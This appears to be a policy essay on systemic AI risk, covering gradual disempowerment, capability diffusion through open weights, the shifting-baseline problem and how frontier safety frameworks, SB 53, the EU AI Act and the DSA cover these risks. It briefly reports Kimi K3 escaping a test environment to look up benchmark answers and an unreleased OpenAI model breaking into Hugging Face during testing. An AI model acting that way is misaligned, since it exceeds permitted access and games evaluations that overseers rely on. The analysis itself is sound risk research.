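AI assistants have spread quickly. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to a figure cited by Sharma and colleagues. This shows how many people a gradual effect could reach, but not how much they delegate to AI, since someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone who lets AI run a business.

Labor's share of income, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers, is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. They put it at about 60% in the United States. A long, steep fall would fit their argument but wouldn't prove it. The US share was already falling in the 2000s, before today's AI, and economists disagree about the causes. The rest of the income also goes to people, as owners. A stable share could be misleading too, because the 40 caseworkers who sign whatever the system drafts still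 draw salaries.

There is some direct evidence that people lose skills after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors at four Polish centers began using it to spot growths that can become cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop, and it doesn't show whether the skill would return with practice.

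Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing influence. Sharma and colleagues don't count sailors as disempowered if satellite navigation has left them unable to navigate by the stars. They would count people who lose a skill they need to see the world accurately or act on their values. A caseworker's ability to tell that a decision is wrong seems to be such a skill.

### Would people put up with it?

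In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for leaving out how societies fight back. In their scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, the public stays passive, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. Jedlička thinks history makes all of this unlikely.

People respond to what they expect a technology to do, so fear of losing control to AI could produce laws, strikes or sabotage long before anyone has lost control. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a case in which the expected arrival of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI.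 Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were.

The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, so a single worldwide path to disempowerment is doubtful. Within countries, some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resent machines telling them what to do. Jedlička expects conflict between such groups rather than a smooth decline.

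This is a good objection to the scenarios as forecasts, but it is less convincing as reassurance, since the machine-breakers lost. The writers' strike worked because the studios needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of bargaining power. Jedlička notes that they also expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution. But nothing in Kulveit's argument rules out that people could act while employers and governments still need them.

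Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI's spread, that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The paper also gives no method for working out when resistance would succeed.

### Is adoption slow enough for institutions to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan presents the thesis, developed with Sayash Kapoor, that AI will change society about as slowly as earlier technologies did. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, such as the language model; firms' development of products based on it; early use; and the longer period in which people and organizations adapt. A model can improve overnight, but Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and useful products, which tests of the model alone don't reveal.

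Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI adoption to the adoption of electricity. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers, not just replace steam engines with electric motors. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, which would leave people in control.

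The survey is more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since. These gains don't refute the thesis, because it is mostly about how fast organizations change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers against changing their minds just because one new model, GPT-5, had disappointed them, and one impressive model shouldn't settle the question either.

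Slow adoption gives institutions time, but it also makes each step less noticeable, and Kulveit and colleagues never claimed that disempowerment would be quick. The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions will use the time well. They could establish real supervision, or they could just have 40 people sign drafts. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, observes that the thesis is not an argument against laws that address AI's present harms, including the displacement of workers.

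### Owners, voters and officials could keep control

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, raises another objection in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that some people would stay in charge. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. AI might produce most culture, but people with money would still choose what to watch. Only dozens of people lead the main governments and AI companies, and they could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose power.

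Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence under these conditions, leaving power extremely concentrated in a small elite. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of *all* humans, with AI that does what people want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so a society without wages would depend on the state even more. Its people, like pensioners today, couldn't earn back savings they lost. Kulveit also doubted that people who hold power formally keep it in practice. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. And culture shapes what people want, so consumers' choices are a weaker control than they seem.

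Another participant pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. So the example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that powerful people give up power without noticing.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, around 20 AI companies compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering models that are honest about awkward subjects. Nobody then receives a clear warning, and elites are too numerous and too suspicious of one another to agree on limits. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because honesty is useful in too many tasks for the market to eliminate it, and people who saw the danger would have strong reasons to act.

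Voters are a harder case than owners, because their power depends on governments continuing to respect elections. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison, since they need less tax from their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so it isn't a test of the whole argument.

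Davidson and Kulveit disagree more about what would happen to the elite than about what would happen to most people. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control while billions of people lost it, many would call that a catastrophe. It would also be the power centralization that none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged. Davidson would also postpone much of the work, because people would have time to study a gradual problem and AI could help them respond. Waiting is reasonable as long as people can still reverse course once the problem is clear.

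### What would count for or against the hypothesis

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking human influence in the economy, culture and politics separately. Some observations would help to tell their account from its rivals:

| Area | Would support the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Labor's share falls for years where AI spreads fastest, and few people own the assets that gain | Wages hold up, or taxes and wider ownership share the gains |
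| Decisions | AI spends money and decides cases without approval, and staff miss errors planted to test them | Staff find the planted errors and overrule the AI |
| Culture | AI makes most popular content, and opinion moves toward giving AI more power | People keep choosing work that they judge to be good for them |
| Politics | Policy follows public opinion less closely as governments need fewer workers | Voters and unions win limits on AI, and governments enforce them |
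| Reversal | Organizations try to take tasks back from AI and fail | Organizations take tasks back at a tolerable cost |

Higher incomes alone wouldn't disprove the hypothesis, because people could grow richer throughout the relative stage. This makes it hard to refute, so its supporters should say in advance how many years of healthy wages and responsive governments would change their minds. Trying to reverse adoption would give an answer sooner. For example, the benefits agency could switch off its drafting system for a month and see whether 40 caseworkers can still decide claims correctly and on time. If they can't, the agency is no longer able to stop using the system, even though it is still allowed to.

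## Do ordinary products spread dangerous capabilities?

Misuse, unlike correlated failure and gradual disempowerment, requires someone who intends harm and has access to a capable enough tool. An ordinary AI product can contribute to this risk, even if its provider never thinks about weapons or hacking, because it gives more people access to a general-purpose model. The spread of an AI ability from a few actors to many is called capability diffusion.

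Dangerous abilities often come with useful ones. While the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was training its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's hacking ability rose steadily. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that nobody had set out to teach it to hack, and that the ability came with broad training in coding. A model that is good at repairing software will probably also be good at finding weak points in it, so an office's coding assistant and a criminal's hacking tool can run on the same model.

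### How an ability spreads

One route is resale, where a software firm pays for access to a model and builds a product on it. The firm's customers then get abilities that neither they nor the firm could have created. The model's developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or update the safeguards for everyone as long as it hosts the model.

The developer gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, the files people need to run and modify the model on their own computers. Fortune (2026) reported that the startup Cursor used one of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses another for some of its simpler work. Anyone can download the same files. According to Forkast, users can quickly remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it on machines with no internet connection, where nobody can monitor it.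 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a Kimi model to generate some of the early training data for its own model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleges that Moonshot secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale without permission. Developers can therefore copy an ability from a closed model by training on its answers, even if nobody steals the weights.

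Falling prices make all of these routes easier. Products also determine which tools and accounts a model can use. A chatbot can explain how to reorganize a company's files, but an agent with the company's passwords can reorganize them, even though both may run on the same model.

### Followers catch up while the leaders move on

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread even when developers keep their models closed. Computer chips get cheaper and training methods get better, so each dollar spent on training buys more performance every year:

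performance = f(investment, year), where f rises from year to year

The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. There is also a performance effect: the performance achievable with a given investment rises, which lets the biggest spenders reach capabilities that nobody had before.

Suppose that a dollar buys twice as much training each year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years and about $100,000 in ten. Meanwhile, a developer that kept spending $100 million a year could in three years train a model that would cost $800 million today. (The doubling rate is invented, but real costs have fallen faster at times. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.)

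Dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first in the leaders' models and reach others later. During the delay, the leaders can use their better models for defense, for example by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields that favor the attacker, such as biotechnology. A model that is very good at predicting proteins might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The leaders also lose their advantage if better performance stops making a practical difference, because the followers can then catch up.

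The basic version of this theory assumes that everyone trains their own models. An actor that downloads open weights avoids the cost of training, so the delay depends mostly on how soon a comparable open-weight model comes out.

### How long the delay is in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the public release of its weights and the date when a closed model with at least the same score on a general index of AI ability first became publicly available. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

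Other estimates are mostly longer:

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Leading open-weight models, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
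| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The research group Epoch AI published its average in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking and other cyber skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI's estimate had fallen from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a delay of 4 to 6 months on public tests, so these tests may make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delay longer.

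A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

Prices have fallen quickly as well. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other tests and levels of performance, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, and Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest declines would last. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

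### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to release a strong coding model while limiting its hacking skills. It removed security-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material included. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

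Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 47.7 points from one model to the next, compared with 57.2 points without the cuts, so they removed about a sixth of the increase. This suggests that a developer can't easily separate hacking from coding by filtering data, although stricter filtering might remove more.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot defended the release by pointing out that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company therefore judged its model against what was already available, as many providers would judge an ordinary product.

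### Does one more product add risk?

A sensible first step is to compare the risk with the product on the market to the risk without it, because the difference is the risk the product adds. If a would-be attacker can already get the same help elsewhere for the same price and effort, keeping the product off the market does not reduce the risk.

Many products add almost nothing by this measure. One example is a travel app that answers questions about hotels, built on a model that anyone can use through a free chatbot. Someone who tricked the app into discussing another subject would learn only what they could have learned from the chatbot. If the app refuses more requests than the chatbot does, it's less useful to an attacker.

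Other products give people access they would otherwise lack. If the model's developer bans users who attempt misuse but the travel app doesn't check who its customers are, a banned user could get back to the model through the app. A model can also be "already available" to download but unusable for most people. Kimi K3's weights are free, but they take up 1.4 terabytes, and few individuals own a computer that can run such a model. A firm that hosts it and charges a few dollars a month makes it available to people who couldn't have run it themselves. This hardware barrier falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the leading models within a year.

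A product can also add autonomy. A model's good answers are of limited use to someone who can't carry them out, but a product can plan and complete a long series of steps that the user would otherwise need skill, time or accomplices to finish.

Connections to email, payments or a company's internal systems add risk in a different way, because they let the model act directly, sometimes in ways its user didn't intend. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a restricted test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. An agent that did something similar inside a bank could do more damage than a chatbot with the same abilities.

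An assessor should also consider timing. If a firm releases a capability to the public 60 days before a competitor would have, it adds 60 days of exposure, even if everyone has the capability by the end of the year. How much that matters depends on whether defenders would have used the time to repair their systems.

### How every step can pass

Judging each product against what is already available has a serious weakness, the shifting-baseline problem. Every approved product becomes part of what is available, so the next assessor starts from a higher baseline.

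In an invented example, a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much help the public can get with a dangerous task. Five firms release products one after another. Each firm approves a product if it adds no more than 10 points to what people can already get.

| Release | Help available afterwards | Added by this product | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | | |
| Product 1 | 40 | 10, approved | 10 |
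| Product 2 | 50 | 10, approved | 20 |
| Product 3 | 60 | 10, approved | 30 |
| Product 4 | 70 | 10, approved | 40 |
| Product 5 | 80 | 10, approved | 50 |

Every firm followed its rule honestly, but the same rule would have blocked a single release that went from 30 to 80.

The Kimi case is a partial real example. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test, almost 48 points more than Kimi K3, which Moonshot had introduced only in July. A rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. Compared with DeepSeek's model, K3.1 Pro added nothing to the hacking ability that anyone could download. Both comparisons are correct, and a developer can choose the one that suits it. DeepSeek could also have defended its release by pointing to stronger closed models.

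Ordinary products can follow the same sequence without any new model. One firm's assistant reads email, the next firm's also sends it, and a third firm's also pays invoices. Each assessor can write that customers could already buy nearly the same thing. After a few years, millions of people have agents that can act across most of their accounts, though no assessor considered whether that was wise.

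A fixed baseline, such as the abilities available to the public at the start of 2024, would instead show the total change. Developers' own capability thresholds work partly this way when they don't move with the competition. But a fixed baseline is a poor test for a single product. The travel app would fail it because the free model it runs on is far more capable than anything available in 2024, and withdrawing the app wouldn't change that. The fixed baseline is useful for judging whether all the approvals together have gone too far. Comparison with what is already available is useful for deciding about one product, and it is normally the only comparison a product-level assessment makes.

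### Defenders gain too

A larger total doesn't have to mean more harm, because the same abilities help people protect themselves. Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that this gave defenders a head start of about five months before an open-weight model with similar strengths appeared. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but they accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

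Open weights may be especially useful to organizations left off lists of selected defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The website Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

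Counting newly found flaws can't settle this argument. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, but if that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. A count also doesn't show how much damage each flaw did, or how many flaws attackers would have found without AI.

October 2026 brought so many serious software flaws that some people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Lambert expects the steep rise in recorded flaws to take a long time to level off, but thinks reports of overworked emergency teams may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are now fixing the internet's flaws. That is a fair reading if the rush ends with safer software. It is less comforting for organizations that install updates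 slowly, because an update protects only those who have installed it, and Epoch AI showed in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks before users received the update.

Software is also relatively easy to defend, because one fix can protect millions of computers. There is no equivalent update for the human immune system, so even a successful defense of software would offer little reassurance about biological misuse.

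### Controls on the model and on the product

The developer of a general-purpose model is often better placed to prevent misuse than the firms that build on it. When Moonshot removed training material, it weakened the hacking ability of every future product built on K3.1 Pro. The maker of a travel app can only filter the app's inputs and outputs, and an attacker blocked by one app's filter can move to another app. A developer that hosts its model can also notice one person spreading suspicious requests across several products, if the products pass on enough information to link the requests.

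A developer loses most of its influence over a model once it releases the weights openly. AsiaOne notes that the developer then has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Removing a capability during training is more durable than adding a filter, but someone with enough data and computing power could try to train the capability back in.

Some controls work only at the product level. A model's developer usually doesn't know that a firm has connected its agent to a payroll system, whether the agent can send money without approval, or who holds the login. The firm knows all of this and can easily limit the agent's permissions. An assessment of the travel app could therefore cover hacking and biology briefly, as long as it established that the app gives nobody access they lacked before. An assessment of the payroll agent needs to examine what the agent can do without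 a person's consent, even if its underlying model has become common.

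## Do other rules catch what product assessments leave out?

A travel app's risk assessment can cover biological weapons in a few lines only if someone else assesses the underlying model. Several sets of rules cover more than a single product, applying to the model, the online platform, the financial system or an insurer's whole portfolio. Each applies under different conditions, so each covers a different part of the three routes to catastrophe: direct harm from one product, the failure of many products at once, and harm that builds up slowly.

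### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own set of rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. These frameworks all center on capability thresholds, which means the developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards when a model has it or comes close. The safeguards therefore depend on what one model can do, regardless of how many people depend on it.

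Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025.

| Developer | Subjects with thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; AI that automates research |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control |
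| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |

These are the dangers that a travel app's maker is least able to assess, so the frameworks fill a gap. But they work only if the developer judges its model's abilities correctly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. It was still using its existing framework on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

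Slow harm doesn't fit easily into these frameworks. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and the harm must be severe, measurable by tests of a model's abilities, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Gradual disempowerment might meet most of these criteria, since a permanent loss of influence by definition cannot be remedied. It would probably fail the measurement criterion, because it depends on how much work organizations hand over to AI, which no test of a model can measure. OpenAI also lists five subjects that need more research, but these too concern what a model can do or tends to do, such as resisting shutdown.

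### Have later versions answered Kasirzadeh's objection?

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only devastation that an AI model "directly caused" and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". The second condition is as restrictive as the first. If an attacker could have used any of five similar models, the attack would have happened without the one they chose, so the policy wouldn't cover it.

Kasirzadeh described two kinds of catastrophe that this definition misses. An attacker could combine several models that are each safe alone, and widespread automation could do cumulative damage even if no single system is dangerous. The word "directly" also excludes contributing causes, such as an AI arms race that makes war more likely.

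Version 3.4 drops both conditions and defines catastrophic risks as those of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This new definition addresses Kasirzadeh's objection. Anthropic also writes that the overall risk depends on many developers. Its Risk Reports, planned for every three to six months, cover all its public models together.

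The assessment has changed less. The reports must cover at least the threats in Anthropic's list of thresholds, which are all based on what AI systems can do. Anthropic must do a wider analysis only if it finds that systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own share of that risk is small. Even then, the analysis mainly compares Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', and Anthropic doesn't have to count how many hospitals run on the same model.

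The wider view also led Anthropic to drop a commitment in version 3. Earlier versions bound it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed this because a developer that paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones. The trouble with this reasoning is that every developer can use it. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, could argue that a rival would sell the product anyway.

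Anthropic has added some protection against abuse of this argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors' models already do. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any report that relies heavily on that comparison.

Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so they don't change as competitors release models. But when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold, it may count the added risk as low if similar models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards in some cases after a competitor's release. The shifting-baseline problem can therefore return when a developer decides on release or safeguards, even if it has measured the danger properly.

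### California's SB 53

Company frameworks have become a basis for law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI (not the GovAI Coalition of public agencies), names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

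The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI mentions only deaths in its summary of this threshold. "Materially contribute" is broader than "directly cause", because the model doesn't have to be the main cause.

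But the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

Suppose the AI assistants at 60 hospitals each miss one fatal emergency over a year because of a flaw in their shared model. SB 53 wouldn't cover these 60 deaths, because they happened in 60 separate incidents. If a bad update caused all 60 deaths in one night, a court might well see a single incident, but SB 53 still wouldn't cover it, because a bad update isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. To cover accidental correlated failures, legislators would have to change both that list and the words "single incident". The law already covers many copies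 of a model that evade control together.

SB 53 is stricter than some company frameworks about what counts as already available. It excludes information only if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model, so a developer can't excuse its model's instructions for a weapon by showing that a competitor's model gives the same ones.

### The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

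The AI Act regulates the most advanced general-purpose models separately from high-risk products. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that firms build on the model.

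Article 51 sets out which models fall under these rules. Besides the presumption based on training operations, it lets the European Commission designate models. One factor the Commission considers is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

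The phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover both correlated failure and slow build-up, but the word "specific" is an obstacle. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of it and conclude, with some regret, that a risk probably counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. On that reading, a national outage of hospital booking assistants might not count, because assistants built on an older model could fail just as badly.

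A regulator might get around this by extending an argument from Hacker and colleagues. They argue that large-scale discrimination does count, partly because organizations use the most advanced models more widely, so a bias in them affects more people. The same reasoning could cover outages, since a model's failure does more damage when more hospitals rely on it. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on showing that the most advanced models are the most widely used, and a cheap older model might have more customers.

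The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers more detailed guidance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the code is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, and the features they consider include whether the effects compound and how hard the harm is to reverse. A provider could therefore add correlated failure or gradual disempowerment to its own list.

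At least one large developer, OpenAI, hasn't done so. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists only the same four categories. OpenAI also writes that its work on manipulation is still at an early stage, and that it thinks it can mostly handle this risk better by monitoring use than by testing a model before release. Of the four risks, manipulation is the most likely to cause harm slowly.

The code is also clearer about responsibility within a company than between companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should assign four roles within its own organization: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If a risk comes from three developers' models together, each developer can fill all four roles correctly and still examine only its own model.

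### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, starts from reach instead of capability. Under Article 33, its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
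- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm linked to gender-based violence, public health and minors, including serious damage to people's physical and mental well-being.

Some of these harms build up slowly, such as the behavioral addiction that the DSA's introductory text mentions. The DSA also requires a board of national regulators to work with the Commission on a yearly report about the most prominent and recurrent risks across the largest platforms. Authorities that receive fundamental rights assessments under the AI Act have no such task.

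Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. The DSA doesn't limit systemic risk to the most advanced services, so a risk on an old platform still counts if the audience is large enough. It also doesn't require an effect on the EU market, and market effects are an awkward way to measure damage to an election.

The AI Act's systemic-risk rules may not apply to hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make with confidence. Those rules cover risks specific to the most advanced models, and hallucinations are hard to call specific to those models because newer models tend to make fewer of them. The DSA, however, does cover false AI answers about candidates or voting if they appear on a very large platform or search engine.

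Hacker and colleagues would keep most of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but drop the requirements that the risk come from the most advanced models and affect the EU market. To recognize systemic risk, they propose checking for their four features (wide scale, harm beyond the sum of individual losses, irreversibility and unpredictable spread) at four levels, from a single shared model to a model inside an institution. For example, widespread false AI answers would count as a systemic risk once they had damaged public trust in information so badly that correcting individual errors no longer helped.

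This framework describes correlated failure much better than either law. But it has no numerical cut-offs, and all three harms that Hacker and colleagues test it on (discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage) count as systemic. A regulator with limited staff would also need to know which large-scale harms don't qualify. Critics make a similar complaint about the DSA, which lists systemic risks without defining the term, leaving platforms and regulators to negotiate what it includes.

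The case for the DSA also rests on how it defines risk rather than how much AI it covers. Of the four levels, it handles the combination of model and platform best. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent, on a large scale, on the platform X. But a booking assistant that every hospital in a country uses isn't an online platform, so Article 34 wouldn't cover it however many patients it served.

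The AI Act presumes that a platform's DSA assessment also meets the Act's duties for a model built into the platform, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the platform examines how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. If it assesses them separately, neither assessment will include the combined effect.

### Financial supervisors and insurers

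Financial supervisors already worry about many firms depending on the same supplier. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned in November 2024 that AI could make banks and investors rely on a few providers and react to events in the same way. Its follow-up report in October 2025 found that monitoring was still at an early stage. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common outside suppliers of AI models made up 44% of all those named. Few other industries have a comparable figure, although this one is two years old.

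The EU goes further than surveys. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. The authorities combine the registers to find suppliers that are critical to the whole sector, and oversee them directly. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

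A register like this would have given the hospital group's risk officer much of the missing information about what other hospitals use. It could still miss some models, because a bank may contract directly with a software company that rents its model from someone else. Firms must record the subcontractors behind their critical functions, but a model used for less important work may not appear.

Insurers have to count correlated losses because a single event that produces thousands of claims could bankrupt them. Some have responded by refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in late 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an error by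 an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

An exclusion protects the insurer even if no one has assessed the risk or estimated how likely the losses are to happen at the same time. It applies equally to one chatbot's libel and to a mass failure. It also leaves the loss with the companies that bought the AI products, which know less about the danger than the insurer does. Exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers are worried about the risk, but they are a poor guide to its size. An insurer that covers AI losses has a stronger reason than one that excludes them to find out which customers share a model.

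### Which routes remain uncovered

| Regime | Trigger | Direct harm from one model or product | Many failures at once | Slow build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | A model's abilities | Covered for listed dangers | Empty, except for AI that acts against human control | Empty |
| SB 53 | Training operations and revenue | Covered for listed conduct | Only if the failures are one incident and involve the listed conduct | Empty |
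| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Most advanced general-purpose models | Covered for four named risks | Possible, but not named | Possible, but only manipulation is named |
| DSA | 45 million monthly users | Covered on large platforms | Only on large platforms | Covered on large platforms for some harms |
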